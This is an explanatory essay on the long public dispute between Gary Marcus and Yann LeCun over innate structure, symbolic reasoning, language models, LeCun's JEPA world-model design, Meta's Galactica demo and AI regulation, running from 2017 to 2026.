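# The dispute between Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun over deep learning, language models and credit

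## Who Marcus and LeCun are and how they fell out, 2017–2019

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Yann LeCun, one of the founders of deep learning, have argued in public since 2017 about what neural networks can do and what engineers must add to them. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and training on data adjusts the strengths of the connections. Deep learning means training networks with many layers. Marcus holds that such networks also need symbol manipulation, which means applying explicit rules to discrete symbols and variables, as algebra and ordinary computer code do. LeCun expects networks to learn nearly everything they need from data. The dispute began over an old question about minds, which is how much a learner must have built in before it sees any data. It later spread to the dangers of released models and to who deserves credit for which idea.

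Marcus came to artificial intelligence (AI) from research on children. He studied at MIT under the psychologist Steven Pinker, and the two proposed that children form the English past tense with a rule for regular verbs (add *-ed*) and something like a neural network for irregular ones. In 1999 he and three colleagues reported that seven-month-old infants, after two minutes of listening, could learn a pattern such as ABB (*la ta ta*) and recognise it in syllables they had not heard before. In his book *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), he argued more generally that human thought relies on variables, like the x of algebra, and on operations that work for any value of a variable. He recalled in Nautilus' *Why Robot Brains Need Symbols* (2018) that the book's target was network models with no counterpart to variables. He did not deny that brains are networks. He taught at New York University (NYU)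 and founded Geometric Intelligence, a machine-learning company that Uber acquired in 2016, according to the introduction to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Gary Marcus*.

LeCun is best known for the convolutional neural network, which he developed at AT&T's Bell Labs (O'Reilly, *Yann LeCun*). It applies one small set of connection strengths across a whole image, so whatever detects a circle in the top left corner also detects one in the bottom right. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. He left Meta, formerly Facebook, in late 2025 after about twelve years (Tech Times, *Yann LeCun World Models Bet*, 2026). He too is a professor at NYU, and he is now executive chairman of Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs (LeCun and Manyika, *Learning Abstractions*, 2026).

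### Copying binary numbers

The experiment that best explains Marcus's side dates from 1997; he published it the following year. He trained a small network to return each binary number unchanged, so that 1010 should produce 1010. A person who sees a few such pairs concludes that output equals input, f(x) = x, and can then copy any number. The network saw only even numbers, which in binary always end in 0. Marcus (2020), in *The Next Decade in AI*, gives typical results, among them these:

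| Input | Relation to the training set | Correct copy | Typical output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1010 | in it | 1010 | 1010 |
| 0110 | new, but even | 0110 | 0110 |
| 0011 | new and odd | 0011 | 0010 |
| 1111 | new and odd | 1111 | 1110 |

The network copied even numbers that were not in its training data, so it had clearly done more than memorise. But Marcus reported in *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal* (2018) that it failed on every odd number, turning 15 into 14. Adding units or layers did not help.

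The cause is the training method, backpropagation, which compares each output with the right answer and adjusts the connections slightly to reduce the error. The size of each adjustment depends on how active the unit that the connection comes from was. In even numbers the last input unit is always 0, so the connections from it never change. The last output unit has its own incoming connections, which every training example pushes towards an output of 0. What the neighbouring output units have learned about copying does not carry over to it. The line of code "return x" avoids this problem because its author defined it over a variable, so it does not depend on which examples have been tried.

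Both f(x) = x and "copy everything but the last digit, and write 0 there" fit the training data equally well, so the network arguably made no mistake. People prefer f(x) = x because they assume that the last digit is the same sort of thing as the others, but the network has no such assumption built in. Marcus grants in a footnote that results of this kind depend heavily on how one sets up the problem and represents the numbers. The ambiguity somewhat supports his case, though, because if the data don't determine the rule, something in the learner must, and a designer can put it there. A network forced to use one set of connection strengths for all four digits would copy odd numbers correctly, and LeCun's convolution shares strengths across positions in this way for images.

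### The debate of October 2017

Marcus and LeCun were still on good terms when they debated at NYU on 5 October 2017, with the philosopher David Chalmers moderating. In *Some things @GaryMarcus might say*, Marcus recalls that he sent LeCun a list of points of agreement earlier that day, which LeCun quickly accepted, and opened the debate by reading from it. The announcement by the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness, *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?*, described their remaining disagreement in moderate terms. LeCun held that general mechanisms for learning from the environment would matter most in advanced AI, while Marcus held that systems would stay limited without much more innate machinery for particular domains.

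Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, wrote the issue as a formula a few months later:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here a stands for innate algorithms, r for innate formats of representation, k for innate knowledge and e for experience. A pure blank slate would have no r or k and almost no a. Every learner needs some starting assumptions, because without them it has no reason to generalise one way rather than another, so the dispute is about how much to build in and what kind.

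Marcus had brought to the debate a list of ten things that might be innate. Three concerned the form of thought: structured, algebra-like representations, operations over variables, and the distinction between a type and an instance ("dogs" versus "my dog"). Five concerned the physical world: objects, what one can do with an object, causality, continuity in space and time, and a capacity to represent such things as places, paths and individuals that persist. The other two were a capacity for weighing costs against benefits and translational invariance, the principle that a thing stays the same thing when it moves. Part of the list came from *The Algebraic Mind* and part from the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke's work on what infants know. When Chalmers pressed LeCun on the ten, LeCun answered, by Marcus's account, that none of them needed to be innate.

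Translational invariance is the striking item, because LeCun was denying that AI needed to start with it, yet his best-known invention, the convolutional network, has it built in. Marcus quoted back to him a 1989 report in which LeCun had argued that networks generalise better the more knowledge of the task they contain. LeCun's view was consistent, though, as he made clearer in a discussion at Stanford the following February. See (2018), who moderated it, reports that he called built-in structure a "necessary evil". He argued that any such structure rests on assumptions that are wrong for some of the data, and that convolutional networks might be obsolete within ten years. A network without the constraint, he said, would work equally well but take longer to train. He pointed to the brain, which in his view has no innate convolution but learns the same low-level visual features.

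So Marcus slightly overstated LeCun's position when he wrote that LeCun wanted a, r and k all to approach zero. LeCun accepted built-in structure as a practical aid but expected better learning methods to make it unnecessary. Neither man could prove his case from convolution. Its success showed that the right built-in assumption can make a hard problem learnable with the available data and computers, but not whether a network with less built-in structure could learn it with more of both. It also involved one assumption about images, which is very different from building in causality or the algebra of language.

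Marcus looked for further support in AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero, game-playing programs from the AI company DeepMind. DeepMind had said that its system mastered Go *tabula rasa*, from a blank slate. Marcus objected that its programmers had supplied the rules, the board layout, convolutional layers and Monte Carlo tree search, a procedure that explores possible moves and replies and keeps statistics on their results. For Go, they had also added a routine that exploits the board's symmetry, but they left it out for chess, where rotating a position changes it. Marcus was right that the system did not start blank, although it learned without human games. His inference that the built-in parts explain why it outclassed DeepMind's earlier and plainer Atari-playing system is much shakier, because it depends on his suspicion that DeepMind had tried the Atari system on Go and kept quiet about the failure.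 He offered no evidence for this suspicion. He himself called the positive half of his argument the weaker one.

A machine doesn't necessarily need everything a baby has, and Marcus allowed that this was an open empirical question. Matthew Hutson observed in *Science* that nobody knew which instincts mattered most or how to combine rules with billions of network parameters (excerpted in Bownds, 2018, *A.I. needs to learn like a human child*). He also described an encouraging attempt by DeepMind researchers, who built into a network the assumption that the world consists of distinct objects that interact. Their network predicted the behavior of bouncing balls and falling strings far more accurately than a generic one.

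### *Deep Learning: A Critical Appraisal*

On 2 January 2018 Marcus posted the paper that broke the friendship. It lists ten concerns, most of them qualified by the words "thus far". Three are about learning, namely that deep learning needs a great deal of data, transfers poorly to altered tasks and relies on a stable world. Four are about what networks can represent. Networks have no natural way to handle hierarchical structure such as clauses within clauses, do poorly at inferences that go beyond what a text states, make little use of prior knowledge, and do not inherently separate causes from correlations. The other three matter most to people who want to use the technology, because they are that the systems are opaque, easy to fool and hard to engineer with. *The 30-Year Cycle In The AI Debate* (2018) likens Marcus's paper to the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's survey of an earlier generation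 of AI.

Poor transfer is the best supported of the ten. Researchers at the company Vicarious tested a DeepMind system that had learned the Atari game Breakout, in which a paddle bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The system failed when they changed the height of the paddle or put a new wall in the middle of the screen. Commentators had credited an earlier DeepMind program with realising that it should tunnel through the bricks. Marcus replied that a player who understood walls and paddles would be able to handle such small changes. Robin Jia and Percy Liang tested sixteen models that answered questions about passages of text, and found that adding one distracting sentence to the passages reduced mean accuracy from 75 to 36 per cent.

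Experiments also supported the concern about hierarchy. Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni found that recurrent networks, then the usual kind for language, generalised well when test items differed slightly from training items but failed badly when they had to combine familiar parts in a systematic way. Marcus saw all these failures as the same problem the copying network had shown, which was that it worked only on inputs similar to its training examples. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the experiments do not show that the failures share one cause, let alone that later networks must have the same problem.

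Marcus claimed less in the paper than its reputation suggests. He wrote that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall", but he found no fault with the underlying mathematics and expected the technique to last. "I don't think that we need to abandon deep learning," he wrote. He wanted it to be one tool among many, joined to symbolic systems that handle inference and abstraction. He conceded that symbolic systems on their own had often proved brittle, and he did not have a working combination of the two that did better on all kinds of tasks.

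LeCun dismissed the paper as "mostly wrong", according to Marcus, who repeated the phrase in *How New are Yann LeCun’s “New” Ideas?* (2022) while arguing that LeCun had since adopted much of what he had rejected. Synced's *Gary Marcus’ Deep Learning Critique Triggers Backlash* (2018) reported other reactions from the week the paper appeared. Thomas Dietterich, a senior machine-learning researcher, objected that deep networks learn representations as well as mappings from input to output, and that neural translation already worked better than anything symbolic AI had produced. LeCun agreed ("Tom is exactly right"), said the paper had "exactly zero" valuable recommendations and suggested that Marcus had confused deep learning with supervised learning.

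Supervised learning means learning from examples that carry the right answer, usually a label supplied by a person. Deep learning uses networks with many layers, which can also learn without labels, for instance by predicting the next frame of a video, an approach LeCun favoured. In his paper's section on unsupervised learning, Marcus names LeCun's video work and writes that deep and unsupervised learning are "not in logical opposition". He argues that unsupervised learning still needs masses of data and still lacks explicit variables. The charge partly applies to his evidence, much of which came from classifiers trained on labels, and to his working definition of deep learning as essentially a technique for classifying patterns. It does not apply to the copying experiment, because the right answer there is the input itself and no one has to label anything.

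### November 2018

The argument resumed late that year, after Bengio told *Technology Review* that deep learning needed to be extended to reasoning and causality. Marcus shared the interview approvingly and noted that he had said something similar in *The New Yorker* in 2012. According to Marcus's essay in *Nautilus*, LeCun replied that Marcus hated deep learning, had only just seen its uses, and had no right to criticise because he did not develop algorithms. That last claim is harsher than what LeCun wrote elsewhere in the exchange, where he granted that a critic need not propose alternatives but said that credit for a solution requires proposing one. Against the charge that he hated deep learning, Marcus could point to his own company, which had used it, and to his praise of convolution at the NYU debate.

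In a tweet on 26 November, reproduced by The Next Web (2018), LeCun argued that something was obviously missing, since deep learning existed and artificial general intelligence (AGI, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's) did not, and that "the interesting question is precisely what". He said deep learning, which he defined as "gradient-based learning of non-linear functions", would be "part of the solution". A day later he described Facebook's own StarCraft-playing program as largely rule-based, with a little machine learning.

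Marcus would have agreed with most of that. By the end of 2018 both men thought deep learning was necessary but, in its existing form, insufficient. They disagreed about what was missing. Marcus wanted explicit variables and rules alongside the networks. LeCun, in a 2015 review with Hinton and Bengio, had looked forward to replacing the rule-based handling of symbols with operations on large vectors, the long lists of numbers in which networks encode what they have learned. But his definition of deep learning left some room for Marcus's approach, since it covers any system that learns by gradients, whatever else the system contains. Marcus's favourite example that winter, a DeepMind program by Richard Evans and Edward Grefenstette, would have satisfied both Marcus and LeCun because it learned by backpropagation over continuous versions of symbolic operations.

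## Symbolic reasoning, language models and world models

By 2022 Marcus and LeCun were arguing mainly about large language models (LLMs), neural networks trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. The best known was OpenAI's GPT-3. OpenAI researchers had found in 2020 that such models predicted words better as they grew, which encouraged the company to rely on scaling, meaning adding parameters, data and computing power without changing the basic design. In *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, 2022), Marcus argued that scaling would not produce machines people could trust.

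Marcus wrote that larger models predicted words more accurately, which a model can do without understanding more. He added that this improvement was only an observed trend, like Moore's law for computer chips, and might not last. He suspected it was already faltering. DeepMind had tested models larger than GPT-3 and found that size helped less with truthfulness, reasoning and common sense, and Google researchers had concluded that bigger models were more fluent but no more trustworthy.

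Marcus thought deep learning was good enough for finding a rabbit in a photo collection, where mistakes matter little, but not for radiology or driving. He described a Tesla in self-driving mode that failed to recognise a person holding up a stop sign in the middle of the road. He and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had also given GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person who pours a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's continuation, the person drinks it and dies. Neither failure shows that symbolic methods would have done better. As evidence for that, Marcus cited a 2021 competition in NetHack, a computer game that generates a new dungeon each time, in which a purely symbolic program beat the best deep-learning entries by three to one.

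Marcus still proposed a neurosymbolic, or hybrid, system that combines neural networks with symbol manipulation. He counted DeepMind's AlphaGo as an example because it joined deep learning to tree search. He also pointed out that people have written down most of their knowledge in symbols, and that engineers can formally verify symbolic programs, which they cannot easily do with neural networks.

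### Hard-coded or learned

LeCun's fullest answer was *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, an essay written with the NYU philosopher Jacob Browning and published in the magazine *Noema* later in 2022. It began with past claims about the limits of neural networks. Critics had said that networks could not compute non-linear functions, then that engineers could not train them reliably, and later that networks needed too many hand-labelled examples. Researchers overcame each obstacle. Browning and LeCun described symbolic reasoning as the latest supposed wall and advised readers not to "mistake hurdles for walls".

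They agreed with Marcus that human-like AI must be able to manipulate symbols, but asked whether designers have to hard-code this ability or a network can learn it from examples. They preferred learning partly because training a network requires its functions to be differentiable, which roughly means that a small change in a connection produces a small, smooth change in the result. The training method can then calculate which way to adjust the connection, which it can't do with a conventional module of discrete rules. Their preference also rested on the view that people invented symbols to coordinate their activities and that each child learns them, much as children learn maps or rituals.

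Browning and LeCun cited the partial successes of GPT-3 and similar models as evidence that networks were learning symbolic reasoning. They admitted that the skill was unreliable. The image generator DALL-E could draw a Roman sculpture of a bearded philosopher in a tropical shirt, but it sometimes drew a pink beagle when asked for a beagle in a pink harness chasing a squirrel. They saw such errors as a matter of degree. They wrote that Marcus saw symbolic reasoning as all or nothing, and believed that a system without it at the start would never have it.

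In *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, Marcus replied that they had confused how a system arises with how it works. If a network learns to manipulate symbols, the result contains both a network and symbol manipulation, and "a learned hybrid is still a hybrid". He also denied holding the views they attributed to him. *The Algebraic Mind* had left open whether symbol manipulation is innate, and he expected deep learning to progress, though not to handle reasoning or the combination of parts into wholes by itself. He also did not want simply to add a module of rules to a network, since researchers were exploring many ways to combine the two.

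Marcus was right about his book, which explicitly says that the experiments do not guarantee innateness. But the title of his *Nautilus* essay and its remark about diminishing returns gave readers reason to think he meant that progress was ending. The dispute over the word "hybrid" is largely about its definition. If Marcus's definition includes networks that have learned everything they know about symbols, LeCun could build a hybrid without changing his research programme.

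Marcus replied that deep learning's record of getting past supposed walls was weak evidence that it would continue to do so, since start-up valuations had also kept rising until they fell. He gave distribution shift as a more specific reason for doubt. This occurs when a system is given cases unlike those it was trained on. Google's Minerva, then the newest model for mathematics, scored about 50 per cent on a hard high-school exam but still struggled to multiply four-digit numbers. This argument is better than the analogy with start-ups, but it is also partly inductive, because Marcus infers from the failures of several generations of networks that later ones will fail in the same way.

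Marcus fairly complained that Browning and LeCun did not discuss the infant experiments. But those experiments concern how people come to reason, and a machine might come to reason in a different way. Both sides did address one question that engineers could test, which was whether deep-learning systems can learn to manipulate symbols. Marcus divided systems into those that have symbol manipulation built in, those that lack it but can learn it, and those that cannot learn it properly even with suitable training. He put the deep-learning systems of 2022 in the last group. Browning and LeCun thought that such systems had already begun to learn it.

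LeCun was blunter that year in a ZDNET interview, *Meta's AI guru LeCun*. He said that he did not know how to add symbolic reasoning on top of neural networks, and that Marcus had never written a peer-reviewed paper on AI. Marcus replied by sending ZDNET a list of five papers. LeCun also said in the interview that scaling was "necessary, but not sufficient", which is close to what Marcus had written in March.

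### LeCun's design for a world model

LeCun had set out his own alternative in June 2022 in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. He begins by observing that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while a machine needs enormous numbers of trials. He argues that people learn faster because they already have a world model, an internal representation of how things are and how they change, which they use to predict and plan. A new driver can therefore predict that fast cornering is dangerous without first skidding off the road.

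The design has six modules:

- Perception estimates the current state of the world from the sensors.
- The world model fills in what the sensors miss and predicts future states.
- The cost module computes a single number for the agent's discomfort. One part is hard-wired and covers basic drives such as avoiding damage. The other part, the critic, learns to predict future discomfort.
- The actor proposes actions.
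- Short-term memory stores states and their costs.
- The configurator adjusts the other modules to the task.

To plan, the actor proposes a sequence of actions and the world model predicts the state that would follow each one. The cost module adds up the costs of the predicted states:

total cost = C(s[1]) + C(s[2]) + … + C(s[T])

Here s[t] is the predicted state at step t and C is its cost. Because every module is differentiable, the actor can compute how a small change in each action would alter the total cost, and it uses this to improve the sequence gradually. It then carries out the first action, observes the world again and repeats the process. Engineers have long steered rockets by a similar method, using equations written by people. LeCun wants the machine to learn its world model and part of its cost function instead.

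The hard part is training the world model. An LLM can give a probability to every word in its dictionary, but nobody knows how to do the same for every possible frame of a video. LeCun told ZDNET that he had given up about two years earlier on predicting video in full detail. His example was a self-driving car, which must predict where other cars will go and whether a child will run after a ball. The car cannot predict how the leaves on roadside trees will move in the wind or how a pond behind them will ripple, and it does not need to.

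LeCun's solution is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA). Suppose x is a piece of video and y is what comes next. One network, an encoder, turns x into an abstract representation s_x, and another turns y into s_y. A third network, the predictor, tries to produce s_y from s_x, so it never has to reconstruct the frames themselves. The error is

E(x, y, z) = D(s_y, Pred(s_x, z))

where D measures distance and z stands for whatever x cannot reveal, such as whether a car will turn left or right at a fork. The encoder can leave out the leaves because including them would only make s_y harder to predict.

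The encoders could also make prediction perfect but useless by giving the same output for every video, a failure that LeCun calls collapse. Training therefore has to keep as much information about the inputs as possible in s_x and s_y while limiting how much z can carry. No one knows how to measure the information in s_x and s_y exactly. One of LeCun's methods makes the components of a representation vary and removes the correlations between them. But as he explained to ZDNET, two quantities can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other, as when they trace out a spiral and the position along it determines both.

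LeCun allowed that the actor might need the kind of tree search AlphaGo used when the choices are discrete, as at a fork in the road. He left open whether minimising a cost function could account for every form of human reasoning. He called the configurator, which has to break a task into subgoals, the "most mysterious" part of the proposal.

In 2025, Mahmoud Assran and colleagues at Meta published *V-JEPA 2*, which included a test on real robots. They trained an encoder and a predictor on more than a million hours of internet video, hiding parts of each clip and having the predictor supply representations of the hidden parts. Using the trained encoder, they reached 77.3 per cent accuracy on a standard test of recognising movements. On a test of predicting a person's next action in a kitchen, the right action was among the top five guesses 39.7 per cent of the time. They then trained a new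 predictor on less than 62 hours of robot video to predict the effects of a robot arm's movements. Given a picture of the goal, the system chose movements whose predicted result was closest to the goal's representation. It picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65 to 80 per cent of attempts in laboratories that had supplied none of the training data.

That is a working version of LeCun's planning loop, and it needed very little robot data. For picking and placing, however, the researchers also supplied pictures of the intermediate stages, a job LeCun had assigned to the configurator.

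### Marcus's objections

Marcus means something different by a world model. He thinks it must contain explicit, structured knowledge about time, space, causes, people and objects, which the system can retrieve directly and use in formal reasoning. In January 2026, after LeCun had left Meta to pursue his approach at AMI Labs, Marcus praised him in *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun* for trying something new, but predicted that he would probably fail. Marcus described JEPA as another opaque network and said several years of work on it at Meta had produced little. He also quoted with approval a LinkedIn post that said JEPA contains no geometry, physics or causal map and cannot recover once its input differs too much from its training data.

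The post goes too far, because a network can encode facts about space without storing them in a form people can read. The robot arms could hardly have grasped objects in new rooms if V-JEPA 2 had encoded no such facts. LeCun had predicted in 2022 that a network would learn depth in this way, because depth is the simplest explanation of how a scene changes when the camera moves. Marcus's own objection is harder to answer, because nobody can look up a fact in a JEPA or check a chain of inference in it, and success at moving cups does not show that it could support either.

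The best evidence for his alternative came a few weeks later from Timothy Duggan and colleagues at Tufts University, whose results Marcus, in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI*, reported. They used the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of pieces of different sizes one at a time and never puts a larger piece on a smaller one. The same rule solves it for any number of pieces. The researchers compared a hybrid, with a network for perception and a symbolic planner, against robot-control models derived from LLMs:

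| | Hybrid | LLM-derived models |
|---|---|---|
| Three blocks | 95% success | 34% for the best |
| Four blocks, not seen before | 78% success | none completed it |

The hybrid also used almost a hundred times less energy. But its designers had built it for this puzzle, as Marcus acknowledged, and a planner that already has the right concepts should be expected to generalise. The result shows that explicit structure helps once somebody has supplied it. Marcus wants a system that works out the structure for itself, and he does not claim to have one. The comparison did not include a JEPA.

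### Agreement about language models

Marcus and LeCun came to hold nearly the same view of LLMs. After OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, LeCun answered questions about it on Twitter, and Marcus wrote that he would not have disagreed with a single word. LeCun's statements support this. On 4 February 2023 he tweeted, "On the highway towards Human-Level AI, Large Language Model is an off-ramp". He called LLMs an off-ramp again in an interview with *Time*, where he said that researchers, himself included, had not expected them to work so well, but that making them bigger would not bring human intelligence. In September 2023, LeCun (2023) told the US Senate's intelligence committee that LLMs had "limited abilities to reason".

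They differ on where the missing knowledge should come from. Marcus wants to use what people have already written down. LeCun thinks most knowledge never gets into text, and he supports this with a calculation in his September 2025 slides. An LLM trains on about 0.9 × 10¹⁴ bytes of text, which would take a person 450,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. In that time, two million optic nerve fibres, each carrying about a byte a second, deliver 1.1 × 10¹⁴ bytes. The totals are similar, but bytes are a crude measure, because what a child sees at one moment is mostly what it saw the moment before.

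### The proofs of 2026

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 articles with new results from many parts of mathematics. Its models had worked on each for about three hours on average, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). The release, which the computer scientist Scott Aaronson described in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that even slightly improving on the standard approximations is intractable for many optimisation problems. OpenAI also proved that randomness adds no power to computation with very little memory. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers, with the help of Anthropic's model Claude.

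These results count heavily against the pessimistic reading of Marcus's 2022 essays, in which he treated Minerva's trouble with multiplication as a sign that networks could not master abstraction. Marcus (2023) repeated the point in *Math is hard*, which discussed a model that still got products wrong after being trained on 50 million arithmetic records. He wrote that 70 per cent would be a great score for free throws in basketball but not for multiplication. He was right that a system which has learned multiplication should get every product right. But multiplication turned out to be a poor guide to general mathematical ability, as it is with people, since good mathematicians also make mistakes when they multiply large numbers in their heads. An AI agent that can write and run a program can also use one to do the multiplication.

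Marcus answers that the program is symbolic, and so is Lean, the proof checker OpenAI used, which accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules. He had already taken this view. His *Noema* reply listed programming languages as systems with symbol manipulation fully installed, and the *Nautilus* essay gave formal verification as a reason to want symbols. By that standard, a network working with Lean is a hybrid in the same sense as AlphaGo.

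He did not say in either essay that such a pairing would soon solve famous open problems, and he raised his narrower reservations only afterwards. In *Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, published the day after the release, Marcus (2026) complained that OpenAI had not disclosed whether its model used Lean only to check finished proofs or also while searching for them. He wrote that the system might be a real step towards AGI or might have no use outside fields where a machine can check the answers. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude*, Marcus (2026) called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressed that Alpöge had guided the work for months. That point applies much less to 722 results that took about three hours each.

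The missing details matter for the *Noema* dispute, though perhaps less than Marcus suggests. A proof checker can reject bad proofs, but something else has to produce the good ones. Unless OpenAI's system contained another symbolic component, a network learned to find the proofs, as Browning and LeCun had said networks could. The checker, Lean, made the results reliable, which is the role Marcus had given to symbols.

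LeCun replies that text and symbols are easy for AI and the physical world is hard. He had said so well before the proofs. In his 2022 paper he contrasted words, which come from a finite list, with video, which does not. In LeCun (2024), a set of slides, he pointed out that any ten-year-old can learn to clear the table and fill the dishwasher in minutes, while no robot can. In his September 2025 slides, he listed proving theorems among the things AI could already do and asked where his domestic robot was. Early in 2026 he told Manyika that mathematics suits current methods because a machine can check a proof and so rate its own attempts. He added that systems that generate many candidates and choose among them are no longer pure LLMs.

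His record on reasoning is weaker. In 2022 he wrote that current models were capable of only "very limited forms of reasoning", and he blamed their lack of abstract variables to search over. Systems that search through text have since reasoned much better than his explanation implied, though he still considers their kind of search primitive.

His claim about the physical world is also harder to test than it looks. The test in the slides is a car that can drive itself anywhere, but he had told ZDNET that companies might build one without common sense if they mapped the world and programmed enough special cases by hand, so such a car would not show that he was wrong. A household robot that ran on a scaled-up language model and learned new chores as quickly as a child would be much stronger evidence against him.

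## Galactica, open models and AI risk

On 15 November 2022 Meta released a public demo of a language model called Galactica. LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, promoted it. He thought language models were useful, though he did not think they alone would lead to human-level AI. Marcus thought Galactica was dangerous. Their quarrel soon widened to what companies may release and whether governments should regulate them.

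### Three days online

Meta built Galactica to help scientists keep up with new papers. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) report in *Galactica* that they trained it on 106 billion tokens, or fragments of text, 83 per cent of which came from 48 million scientific papers. They hoped researchers would use it instead of a search engine and have it write literature reviews and encyclopedia articles. On launch day LeCun tweeted that it would "generate a paper with relevant references, formulas, and everything".

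Within hours, users were posting Galactica's mistakes. It invented papers, crediting some of them to real scientists, and wrote a fluent wiki article on the history of bears in space. Michael Black, director of the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, wrote on Twitter that in every case he tried, the output was wrong or biased "but sounded right and authoritative", Vice reported. Queries such as "racism" and "AIDS" returned nothing, probably because of an automatic filter.

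The evening the examples began to circulate, Marcus called them "pitch perfect and utterly bogus imitations of science and math" in a newsletter post, *A Few Words About Bullshit*. He expected high-school students to love the system and use it to fool their teachers.

Meta closed the demo on 17 November, two weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT (VentureBeat, 2023). "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it," LeCun tweeted. "Happy?" He also linked approvingly to a reply telling Marcus that people like him had "abused the model and misrepresented it". The statistician Andrew Gelman found this absurd. In *Bigshot chief scientist of major corporation can’t handle criticism* (2022), he pointed out that Meta, not Marcus, had taken the demo down, and that the company's own statement had thanked the public for its feedback.

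### Test scores and collected failures

The biologist Carl Bergstrom called Galactica a "random bullshit generator", in a remark that The Algorithmic Bridge collected with other scientists' reactions. The test results that Taylor and colleagues published show that it was not random:

| Test | Galactica | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Write out a named equation | 68.2% | 49.0% (GPT-3) |
| Multiple-choice mathematics | 41.3% | 35.7% (DeepMind's Chinchilla) |
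| Harder mathematics problems | 20.4% | 8.8% (Google's PaLM) |
| Name the paper that introduced a machine-learning concept | 51.9% | 30.9% (best search method) |
| Supply the missing citation in a passage | 36.6% | 8.2% (best search method) |
| Choose the true answer to questions that invite common errors | 26% | 21% (Meta's earlier OPT) |

Galactica beat its rivals on all six tests, but it got the missing citation wrong nearly two times in three. A search engine that fails at this task still returns a real paper, whereas a language model can make one up. LeCun's launch tweet had none of the researchers' caution. They called the score for truthfulness low and wrote that developers would need a way to verify a model's output before putting it into production.

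The failures that users posted prove that Galactica could invent papers, but they don't show how often it did so, because people deliberately tried strange prompts and shared the worst results. To measure the rate, researchers would need a random sample of the questions scientists really ask. They would also have to find out what readers did with the false text to measure the harm. The published tests give rates only for short questions with known answers, while most of the complaints were about whole articles.

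LeCun defended Galactica as a writing aid, comparing it to driver assistance, which reduces the driver's effort but doesn't do the driving. This defence has some merit, since the researchers had used Galactica to help write their own paper, including to suggest citations they had missed, and an expert can reject a bad suggestion. But it is hard to reconcile with a promise to generate a complete paper, and the demo was open to people who couldn't have spotted the errors.

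He also argued that critics could not point to anyone such models had harmed. This was a fair point, but a demo that lasted less than three days could hardly have produced much evidence either way.

### Cheap misinformation

Marcus was more worried about people who want to produce false text. A month after Galactica's release, he wrote in *Hoping for the Best as AI Evolves* (Marcus, 2022) that systems like ChatGPT posed "a real and imminent threat to the fabric of society". In a conversation excerpted by Mind Matters, he agreed with the journalist Ezra Klein that such systems would drive the cost of producing bullshit to zero while accurate information stayed as expensive to produce as before. Higher test scores don't address this concern, because a propagandist doesn't need an accurate model and may well prefer a more capable one.

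The later evidence is stronger for unreliability than for propaganda. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for submitting court decisions that ChatGPT had invented, and lawyers have since filed hundreds of documents with similar errors. Black had feared similar accidents in science.

AI misinformation did much less apparent harm in elections up to 2024 than Marcus's language suggested, even though elections are where one would expect it to do the most. Researchers at the Alan Turing Institute examined 112 national elections and found signs of AI interference in 19, with no clear evidence that it changed a result. The Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan looked at 78 political uses of AI-generated media from that period. About half were not meant to deceive anyone, and most of the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without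 AI. Getting people to see and believe falsehoods had probably always been harder than producing them. Marcus was right that the cost of producing them would fall, but he seems to have overestimated how much difference that would make.

### The pause letter, the Senate and SB 1047

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. It warned of propaganda and of losing control of civilisation. Marcus signed the letter and told Reuters that it wasn't perfect but "the spirit is right". In an essay that week he argued that AI does not have to be superintelligent to cause serious problems, so he could support a pause while doubting that GPT-4 was anywhere near AGI.

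LeCun tweeted that he had not signed and disagreed with the premise. In a public conversation with the AI researcher Andrew Ng that April, he said he favoured regulating products that reach the public but saw no point in regulating research and development. The laboratories did not pause.

Marcus testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 16 May 2023, alongside OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. He proposed a national and an international AI agency, with safety reviews before wide release, like those for new drugs, and the power to recall systems afterwards. Senator Josh Hawley doubted that an agency would work, because industries tend to capture the agencies that supervise them, and asked why Congress shouldn't simply let injured people sue. Marcus answered that a lawsuit can take ten years or more, and that existing law was not written for "wholesale misinformation", such as a foreign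 government putting out billions of false items, no single one of which does much damage. Marcus (2026) reprinted the exchange with approval in *Liability, regulation, and AI’s new false dichotomy*, and he still wants both lawsuits and regulation.

Marcus and LeCun took opposite sides again in 2024 over SB 1047, a California bill covering AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write and follow a safety plan, and allowed the state to sue them if a model caused a catastrophe. LeCun opposed the bill because it regulated a technology instead of its uses. He also expected it to end open releases, since no company would publish a model if it might be liable for what other people did with it. Marcus urged the governor, Gavin Newsom, to sign the bill, though he thought it far too weak. Newsom vetoed it that September, objecting that it selected models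 by size and cost without considering whether they were used in risky settings.

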